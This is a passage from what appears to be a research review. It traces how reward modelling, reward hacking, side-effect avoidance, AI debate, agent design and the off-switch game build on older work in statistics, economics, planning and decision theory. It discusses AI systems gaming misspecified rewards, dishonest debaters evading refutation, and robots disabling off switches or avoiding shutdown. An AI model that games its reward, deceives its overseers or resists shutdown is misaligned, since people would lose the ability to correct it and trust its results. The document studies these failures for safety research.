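Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula is the choice rule from the previous section with two options and σ set to 1.

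Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician better known for set theory, had published it in 1929 (some sources give 1928) to rate chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth write in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that Bradley and Terry "independently rediscovered it". Zermelo had also described an algorithm for calculating the ratings, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Hamilton and colleagues also mention a 1988 derivation of the model whose author seems not to have known of a similar one from 1986.

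Papers on reward models tend to credit only the formula's rediscovery. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, calls the formula standard in RLHF and cites Bradley and Terry but not Zermelo. The omission probably does no harm, because the two versions are the same model and statisticians still study Zermelo's work. Research on faster variants of his algorithm continues in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Reward modellers have little use for that algorithm, since it calculates a separate rating for each player, while they train one network to score any text.

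The statistical literature is more useful for understanding the model's assumptions. If people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, the formula requires them to prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good derived the formula from this condition in 1955. Because of this condition, no set of scores can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

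Statisticians also worked out when the data are sufficient to rate every player. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other, or some ratings become infinite. A chess tournament can meet this condition, but in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues each response appeared in only one comparison, so rating each response separately would have been impossible. A reward model avoids this problem because the network tends to give similar texts similar scores. Its accuracy on unfamiliar text then depends on how well the network generalises, which the classical theory does not cover.

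### Reward models and text-evaluation metrics

NLP researchers were already scoring machine-written text with metrics such as BLEU before RLHF. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Sebastian Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do nearly the same job. Both take a text and return a score that should agree with human judgment. Developers use reward models to improve a system and metrics to find out where it needs improving. Gehrmann says the main difference is that metrics tend to be specialised, while reward models tend to measure broad abilities across many tasks.

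From about 2016, NLP researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on evaluation metrics. Some systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well, but this happened less when researchers switched to metrics that compared meanings instead of words. RLHF came from research on games and robots in 2017. When its developers applied it to summaries in 2020, they compared their preference data with an old word-matching metric but not with the newer meaning-based ones. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, does not cite the earlier work on training text generators by reinforcement learning.

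To measure how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on metrics and up to 300 on reward models from 2021 to 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric", "reward" and "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work on the same subject, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers. The works that metrics papers cited in 2025 were 5.0 years old on average, compared with 3.6 years for reward-model papers.

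Gehrmann warns that the exact numbers depend on the choice of keywords, which were chosen for precision and so miss some relevant papers. A crossing rate below 10% also looks less extreme given that the same method assigns only 15–20% of the citations in metrics papers to their own field. Growth may explain part of the age difference, because the null model predicts younger references in the faster-growing field. The number of papers on reward models is growing quickly, while the number that mention evaluation metrics fell in 2024.

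Gehrmann considers the objection that the separation is harmless because the two fields have little to teach each other, and answers it with two experiments. The first uses RewardBench-M, a test in which a model has to pick which of two translations human judges rated higher. The paper that introduced the test reported that large models struggled with the harder pairs and concluded that these needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but it did not try a translation metric as a baseline. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of hard pairs that each model judged correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

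| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (550 million parameters) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi was the best judge of translations into Chinese and almost the best for translations into German, but it did much worse on translations into English. Gehrmann's statement that it beat the larger models on Chinese is therefore true only for translations into Chinese. Across all four columns it averaged 68%, against about 72% for each of the others. That is still impressive for a model less than 2% of Aya's size, and the test's creators would have had good reason to include it.

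In the second experiment, Gehrmann asked several large language models whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarised. The models' answers correlated with human judgments at 0.50 at most, while an older metric trained for this task reached 0.59. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on similar data, and another study with a similar design found the opposite. Gehrmann concludes that it is unclear whether general models have caught up.

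This case therefore gives some support to premise 4, that later authors missed relevant results. However, the missed work, CometKiwi, was only three years old and came from a neighbouring field, so measuring citation age could not have revealed the problem.

Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. If developers train and evaluate a system with the same score, a good result may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the score's flaws.

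### Goodhart's law and multitask incentives

This danger is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", published by the management scholar Steven Kerr in 1975, collected examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

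In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the problem mathematically. In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the best contract may reduce or even eliminate pay for measured results.

Suppose a teacher divides working time between test practice and creative problem-solving, and the pupils' benefit is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary, a conscientious teacher works 10 hours a week, 5 on each task, and the benefit is 5. A bonus for test scores might persuade the teacher to work 12 hours, with 11 on test practice. The benefit falls to about 3.3, even though the teacher works longer and the test scores are accurate. The result depends on the two tasks drawing on the same hours.

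Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the corresponding problem in AI as reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in an easy way that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. They list Goodhart's law as one of several causes and credit it to economics. In their example, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more and rewards it for using bleach, so the robot pours bleach down the drain.

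Amodei and colleagues also wrote that there was less prior work on reward hacking than on problems that arise during learning. This may have been true of machine learning, but economists had been publishing theorems about misdirected incentives for 25 years. Premise 4 is nevertheless false for Goodhart's law itself, which AI safety researchers knew by name and have since adopted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it to explain why models learn to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers want.

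Two years after *Concrete Problems*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, borrowed openly and in detail from the economic literature in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start from the fact that almost no contract specifies what should happen in every circumstance. They match the reasons for this with reasons why reward functions go wrong: nobody can think of every circumstance, careful drafting is expensive, and some things that matter cannot be measured. They conclude that designers should routinely expect misspecified rewards and plan for them.

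They also explain Holmström and Milgrom's result and apply it to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers. A designer may therefore have to keep the reward for speed low so that it doesn't overwhelm the less reliable reward for consideration.

Some economic remedies do not carry over to AI. One standard solution is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of each decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it people's true goals, which is the problem alignment researchers started with. Unlike employees, who have their own goals and need incentives, an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But when that goal differs from what the designer really wants, the two are in conflict much as an employer and employee would be.

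In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete goal does more harm than good. In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of these four values, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement.

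The numerical example below uses these formulas, on the assumption that the system takes resources equally from diversity and well-being and that neither can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

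The reward rises throughout, but the total benefit rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, every fixed reward that omits something people care about eventually has this effect, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the illustration, the floor of zero limits the loss. They also proved that the system can stay beneficial if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or, under further assumptions, if people update the reward often enough.

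Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr and the 2018 paper on contracts but not Holmström and Milgrom. Hadfield-Menell already knew Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result, because he had co-written the 2018 paper that explains it, so this was not an unknowing rediscovery. The theorems also differ. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker finds effort costly and the employer decides how strongly to reward it, while the robot in the later model keeps optimising at no cost, so the losses have no limit.

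### The optimizer's curse

A score can also mislead when nobody games it, because somebody picks the option that scores best. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this problem in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one probably has a positive error, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated.

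Suppose all the options are worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. In Smith and Winkler's example, which has three options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average rises to 1.54 with 10 options and 2.51 with 100. The right-hand columns of the table show the results when the true values also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.

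| Number of options | Best estimate, all worth 0 | Best estimate, true values vary | True value of that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

When the true values vary, choosing the best-looking option is still the right decision, but half of its apparent advantage is luck. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to move each estimate towards the average before using it. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error has standard deviation s, then

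adjusted estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (estimate − m)

In the table τ and s are both 1, so the adjustment halves each estimate. If the options are all worth the same, τ is 0 and the apparent advantage disappears entirely. (In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of the original paper's figures for options with different true values, but the pattern was unchanged.)

The idea has had several names. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists "post-decision surprise", from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March, and "winner's curse", the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article on the problem in the oil industry.

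In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues published results that overlapped with Smith and Winkler's at almost the same time, in 2007, without having worked from their paper. Each paper contained material that the other lacked. Gelman's has been cited three times in nearly 20 years, which he blames partly on its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

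Some machine learning researchers know this literature. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler as well as Harrison and March. It studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, measure the effects and keep the change with the best measured effect. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the average measured improvement will be about half of e.

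### Over-optimised reward models

A developer who generates 100 responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest is in much the same position as Smith and Winkler's analyst. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised against those. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

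Aouad and colleagues asked how the largest achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They found that it grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised system has moved from the original. Too little movement wastes the data, while too much exploits errors in the reward model. To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. The gains clearly diminish, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well as its square root.

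Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent, normally distributed values with noisy feedback, which is close to Smith and Winkler's set-up. The mathematics also overlaps, because the expected maximum of n such values is approximately √(2 log n) when n is large. But Smith and Winkler asked how far the option that looks best falls short of its estimate, while Aouad and colleagues asked how much real value selection can gain. They do not cite Smith and Winkler, but reached the relevant statistics through a 2016 paper on selection bias in data analysis, to which they trace the square root of K.

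The optimizer's curse also cannot explain why the gold score falls. In the table above, disappointment grows with the number of options, but so does the true value of the chosen option. A fall requires a different kind of error. According to results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises, selecting high scores still helps if extreme values are more common in the true value than in the error, but if they are sufficiently more common in the error, the highest scores are mostly mistakes and further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm.

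Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an imperfect reward can be useful for an agent of limited ability and disastrous for a sufficiently capable one. The older literature on the optimizer's curse could not have supplied these results.

The score can be completely unrelated to the real goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning, using a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The training reward was deliberately superficial, so the result shows how complete the failure can be but not how often it happens in practice.

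Smith and Winkler's adjustment could still have been useful to reward modellers, because it can change which response wins when some scores are noisier than others. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One response scores 3 with a standard error of 2, and another scores 2 with a standard error of 0.5. The adjustment reduces the first score to 0.6 and the second to 1.6, so the second response wins.

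Between 2023 and 2025, researchers developed methods with a similar effect, such as averaging several reward models or marking down responses whose scores were uncertain. They might have thought of these methods sooner if they had known the 2006 paper, which gives premise 5 modest support. But the adjustment only works if one knows how large the error in each score is likely to be. The reward model's developers usually do not know this for text unlike anything in the training data, and optimisation tends to push a system towards such text.

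## Side effects, debate and software agents: symbolic AI

The recommendation system in the previous section did harm because its reward left out diversity and well-being. Researchers in symbolic AI faced a related problem when they tried to describe actions in logic, and two of them later asked how a program could carry out an order without damaging things the order did not mention. Symbolic AI researchers also developed formal theories of debate and of cooperating software agents long before language models could debate or act.

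### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were writing logical rules from which a program could work out the results of an action. In one example, a person looks up a number in a telephone book and then dials it. They could not prove that the call would succeed without adding an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the book. With n actions and m facts that might change, a programmer could need up to mn such statements. A household robot with 50 actions and 400 facts might need 20,000, nearly all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

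Planning researchers mostly avoided the frame problem by adopting a default. In STRIPS, a planning format from the early 1970s that is still in use, each action lists the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same. This default lets a robot predict that a vase will still be on its stand after the robot opens a door, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer that the vase stays there.

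### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software robot that is told to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they gave a planning program two kinds of standing instruction. A "dont-disturb" condition must stay true throughout the plan and overrides any order. A "restore" condition may become false during the plan, but the robot should make it true again before finishing, though orders take precedence.

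Suppose W₀ is the state of the world when the order arrives, and W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each step. For any condition C:

- dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it is true in every later state.
- restore(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it is true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

Both protect only what was true at the start, so the robot does not have to mend a vase that somebody broke earlier.

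Suppose someone asks a robot to take a box from the hall to the study. The robot has instructions not to disturb an intact vase and to restore the kitchen door to its closed position. The shortest route is a corridor where the box would knock over the vase. Before adding this step to the plan, the planner compares its effects with the constraints and finds a conflict. It then has four options:

- It can ignore the conflict if the vase was already broken at the start.
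- If the vase will break only when it is standing in the corridor, the planner can add the sub-goal of moving it first.
- If the constraint allows an alternative, the planner can satisfy that instead. For example, a rule might say that every file must either exist or have a backup, so the robot can back up a file and then delete it.
- It can reject the step and look for another route.

Suppose the vase is too heavy to move. The robot goes through the kitchen, opening the door on the way. Once the planner has a route to the study, it adds a return trip to close the door. If the robot could not close the door afterwards, it would still deliver the box. But if the corridor were the only route, it would refuse the order.

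The check is quick, though finding a safe plan may take longer. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the robot a utility function, which scores every outcome, but the robot might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

They acknowledged that their approach requires the robot to know the initial state completely, predict every effect exactly, and be the only thing that changes the world. They also had no good way to handle trade-offs. Making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and they could say only that the robot should break as few as possible. A person also still has to specify which things matter, such as vases.

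### Penalties on impact

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used nearly the same example, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase. They doubted that a designer could list every kind of thing the robot might break, and suggested penalising changes to the environment in general. But a robot penalised for any difference from the starting state would also try to stop people from changing things. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already holding something heavy.

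Later researchers tried to make the penalty reflect how much an effect matters. One early idea was to reward the robot for being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this fails once a task requires anything irreversible. After the robot breaks an egg, it can no longer return to the starting state, so it receives no further penalty for other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

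They instead reward the robot for staying able to do other tasks afterwards. In a predictable environment, for each possible future task, this gives the same incentives as a penalty of

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

where n is the number of steps the task would now take, n′ is the number it would have taken if the robot had followed a default policy such as doing nothing, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has left the kitchen door open. The future task of having the door closed would have taken no steps by default but now takes five, so the penalty is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. If the robot has broken the vase, no number of steps will produce an intact one, and the penalty is 1.

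The default policy matters because people also change a robot's environment. Without it, the robot might take food away from someone who is eating, because eating the food would make future tasks involving it impossible. The default policy lets the robot ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

| Approach | What the robot compares with | Who decides what matters | If the task requires breaking the vase |
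|---|---|---|---|
| Dont-disturb | The state when the order arrives | A person, who lists conditions | The robot refuses |
| Restore | The state when the order arrives | A person, who lists conditions | The robot does the task |
| Reward for reversibility | The starting state | Nobody; all irreversible changes count equally | The robot may do it, and further damage costs nothing |
| Future tasks | What would have happened by default | The designer, by choosing the range of tasks | The robot does the task |

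The last entry follows from how Krakovna and colleagues set the weight on future tasks. They used the highest weight that still let the robot finish its current task, so it never refused one. Weld and Etzioni's planner could refuse a task, which is an advantage when some harms are unacceptable no matter what the planner is told to do.

### Who cited the planning work

The frame problem and the side-effects problem are related but distinct. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the frame problem is about describing what an action leaves unchanged, while the side-effects problem is about avoiding unnecessary changes. Both require someone to consider everything that could change. Safety researchers have long known about the connection. Amodei and colleagues cited McCarthy and Hayes in a footnote, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also lists them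 in its references.

Weld and Etzioni's constraints are a much closer match. Amodei and colleagues also cited their 1994 paper, but in a later section on calls for safety research, describing it as a proposal to formalise Asimov's first law of robotics that focused mainly on classical planning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced simple test environments for learning agents, cites Weld and Etzioni directly on side effects, as an example of specifying safety constraints explicitly, an approach it calls "labor-intensive and brittle". Premise 4, that later authors missed the older work, is therefore false for two of the main machine learning papers on the problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) still called the subject "an emerging research topic" 26 years after Weld and Etzioni's paper.

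The clearer omission is in symbolic planning itself. In 2022 Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, brought the problem from machine learning to STRIPS-type planners. They wrote that incomplete objectives seemed to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". They cited Amodei and colleagues but not Weld and Etzioni, whose paper on the same subject appeared at the same conference, AAAI, in 1994 and was reprinted in 2009 in a book on safety in multi-agent systems. Researchers in the older field had apparently lost track of a result that some machine learning researchers knew.

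Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest why planning researchers paid so little attention to side effects. The same person usually wrote both the goal and the description of the world, and included only facts relevant to the task. If the description contains no vases, the planner cannot represent breaking one. Descriptions learned from data may contain many more facts, including some that the person setting the goal has never thought about.

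The 2022 planner did add something new, in two versions. The first minimised the number of facts changed unnecessarily, and the second minimised the number of goals that became unreachable for others. In one test, a robot truck leaked oil that blocked the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts unnecessarily and made all three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. The first version reduced the unnecessary changes to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while the second blocked only one. The second version took 38 seconds to produce its plan, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan.

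The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to harm. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea of side effects to changes in what people know. For example, a robot that tidies the kitchen cupboards may break nothing but leave the owner unable to find the plates.

This case gives only modest support to premise 5, that knowing the older work would have changed the later work. The 1994 paper could have given later researchers a rule for when to refuse and a distinction between temporary and lasting changes. Their main problem, which remains open, was how to protect things that nobody had listed, and the paper offered no solution to it. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that existing methods do not yet meet the requirements for real-world use.

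### Dialogue games and AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which was more truthful and useful, and the winner gets the reward. The researchers hoped that an honest debater would usually win, because pointing out a lie should be easier than defending one. If so, a person could supervise systems that knew far more about the subject.

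Philosophers and AI researchers had already studied formal dialogue games, which have explicit rules for arguing. Charles Hamblin, a philosopher and computer scientist, described such games in 1970. A typical game specifies the permitted moves (claiming, asking for a reason, giving one, conceding or retracting), the replies allowed to each, and how to decide the winner. It also includes a public record of each player's commitments, the statements the player has made or conceded and not withdrawn.

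Suppose Ana claims that a mushroom is edible, and Ben asks why. Ana says that it matches a picture in her field guide and is now committed to both statements. Ben replies that a poisonous species looks the same. Ana can dispute this, give a different reason or withdraw her claim, but she cannot deny having relied on the picture. In many of these games, she loses if Ben's objection is still unanswered when the dialogue ends.

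A 2024 LessWrong post on gaps between alignment research and academic AI criticized the debate proposal for not mentioning about two decades of this research. The two bodies of work do overlap, since both involve opponents who take turns, restrictions on what they may say, and a winner. The post also called the proposal vague and informal, which is a fair description of its rules for what debaters may say but not of its mathematics.

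Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed debate using computational complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check a short proof but can't search through every possible argument. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge has to follow only the one line of argument on which they disagree. In an idealised version of the game, this lets the judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking proofs without a debate covers only NP, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

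"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Dialogue-game researchers mostly asked which conclusions follow from a given set of arguments, and which rules lead players to them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei asked whether a weak judge could use a debate to train much stronger systems. This difference is a good defence of their proposal but not a complete one, because earlier researchers had also studied related questions. By 2003 Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon had studied the computational complexity of formal disputes. In 2008 Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson worked out conditions under which arguers gain nothing by hiding arguments, which is close to the question of whether honesty wins.

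The record of commitments in Hamblin's games might have been the most useful idea to borrow. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in trials with people could escape refutation by shifting the meaning of an ambiguous statement. They addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. Hamblin's games already held players to their earlier statements, although only a debater that is a program can be copied and questioned.

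Barnes and Christiano also found a problem that the older games would not have solved. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest debater cannot find the mistake in it, even while knowing there must be one. Continuing to ask for reasons only makes the argument longer. In formal theories of argument, an argument is usually accepted if nobody has successfully attacked it, so applying their winning conditions directly would favour the dishonest debater.

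According to the LessWrong post, other researchers have since formalised AI debate with argumentation tools at least twice, once using rules modelled on dialogue protocols and once for moral questions. Experimenters have also made progress without these tools. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate, and language model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%.

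Premise 4 is plausible for the 2018 proposal, although a missing citation alone does not show whether its authors knew the argumentation literature. Premise 5 holds more for the rules of debate than for the main idea. Most dialogue games need statements in a form that a program can check for conflicts, while the 2018 proposal relied on a person to judge statements in ordinary language.

### "Agentic AI" and multi-agent systems

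Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting robot was an early software agent, a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings. Since 2023, developers have built agents from language models by letting them use tools, store notes and call one another. Companies often call these systems "agentic AI".

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is a new name for intelligent agents, and that "multiagentic" systems are multi-agent systems. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described agents as programs that act without direct supervision, respond to changes, take initiative and interact with other agents. One of IBM's examples of agentic AI, a home energy system that coordinates a thermostat, lights and appliances, is a multi-agent system by the older definitions.

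The definitions match well enough to call this renaming. Botti has worked on multi-agent systems for many years, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He supports it mainly with company articles and software frameworks, and he doesn't count citations. The separation is also incomplete, since Wooldridge himself co-wrote a 2024 proposal for a communication protocol for networks of language models.

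Botti does not claim that nothing has changed. Many older agents used the belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent stores its beliefs about the world, the outcomes it would like and the goals it has committed to. The agent pursues a goal until it succeeds, finds the goal impossible or switches to something more important. Programmers wrote the agent's library of plans by hand, so the agent could not handle requests they had not foreseen. A language model can turn an unfamiliar request into steps.

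Some older results apply however an agent reasons. Auctions can allocate tasks among language-model agents if their cost estimates are reliable, and voting rules can combine their answers. The idea of shared standards also carries over. From 1996, an organisation called FIPA developed rules for messages between agents from different makers. Botti welcomes Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect models to tools and data, as a step in the same direction. He also expects developers to rediscover the need for structured messages, because agents that communicate in ordinary prose can misunderstand each other and use more words than necessary.

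Only part of the FIPA message language carries over to language models. Each message has a label such as "request" or "inform", which is as useful for a language model as for any other program. But the standard requires the sender of an "inform" message to believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too. A programmer can look up the stored beliefs of a belief-desire-intention agent, but a language model has no such list, and what it writes about its beliefs may be wrong. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh had already objected that outsiders could not check these conditions when agents came from different makers.

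Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb check is similarly limited to actions whose effects are known in advance. Software that runs a language model's commands can block a plain instruction to delete files that have no backup, but it cannot reliably catch the same deletion in a long script that the model has just written, because nobody has listed that script's effects.

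## Shutdown, commitment and cooperation: decision theory and game theory

When nobody can list an action's effects in advance, a person may still be able to stop the agent before it acts. Decision theory can be used to study whether the agent's incentives would lead it to allow this. Alignment researchers have also used decision theory and game theory to ask when an agent should keep a commitment and when two agents should cooperate. They knew these fields better than most of the others in this report, so one would expect them to have missed less of the older work.

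### Good's theorem and the off switch

In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician behind the "intelligence explosion", proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Suppose that an agent has to choose an act a, and can first make an observation with possible results e. Then

Σ_e P(e) max_a E[U(a) | e] ≥ max_a E[U(a)]

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Looking can't be worse, because an agent that looks can still take the act it would have taken without looking. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would change the agent's choice.

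In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to shutdown. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that disabled its off switch would give up 4 in expected value. In Good's version, the expected value is also 6, but the agent finds out for free whether the action is good and then chooses, whereas here the robot gets that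 information from the human's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value, but they cite no source for the theorem. This is absorption, since they name the result and expect readers to recognise it. The right citation is also unclear. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both Good and the statistician Leonard Savage. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, which later authors neglected.

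The off-switch paper mainly adds a human who makes mistakes. The human follows the softmax rule from inverse reinforcement learning, so serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. In the example, the stakes are the same size either way, so the human is equally likely to veto a good action or allow a bad one, with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting at once only if ε is below 40%. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would wait only if ε was below 5%. When the stakes are equal, the robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

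Sometimes that is the right behaviour. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot will also ignore a competent adult. Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

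The older literature also addresses when the theorem fails. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and does not change the outcome by looking. Graves showed that the theorem still holds when the evidence is itself uncertain. In 1988, however, the economist Peter Wakker showed that agents who violate a central axiom of expected utility sometimes prefer to avoid free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* reports that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

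Later work on the off switch examines such exceptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI system might not defer because it might not value learning or might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation, and the system sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, if only the system can see that an action is safe, it may expect a rational human to veto the action wrongly. That paper does cite David Blackwell's statistical work from 1951 and 1953 on when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision.

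Premise 4, that later authors missed the older results, is therefore false for the theorem but more plausible for the exceptions. Those exceptions would not have changed the proof in the off-switch paper, but they could have shown sooner which kinds of agent the proof does not cover.

### Programs that read each other's code

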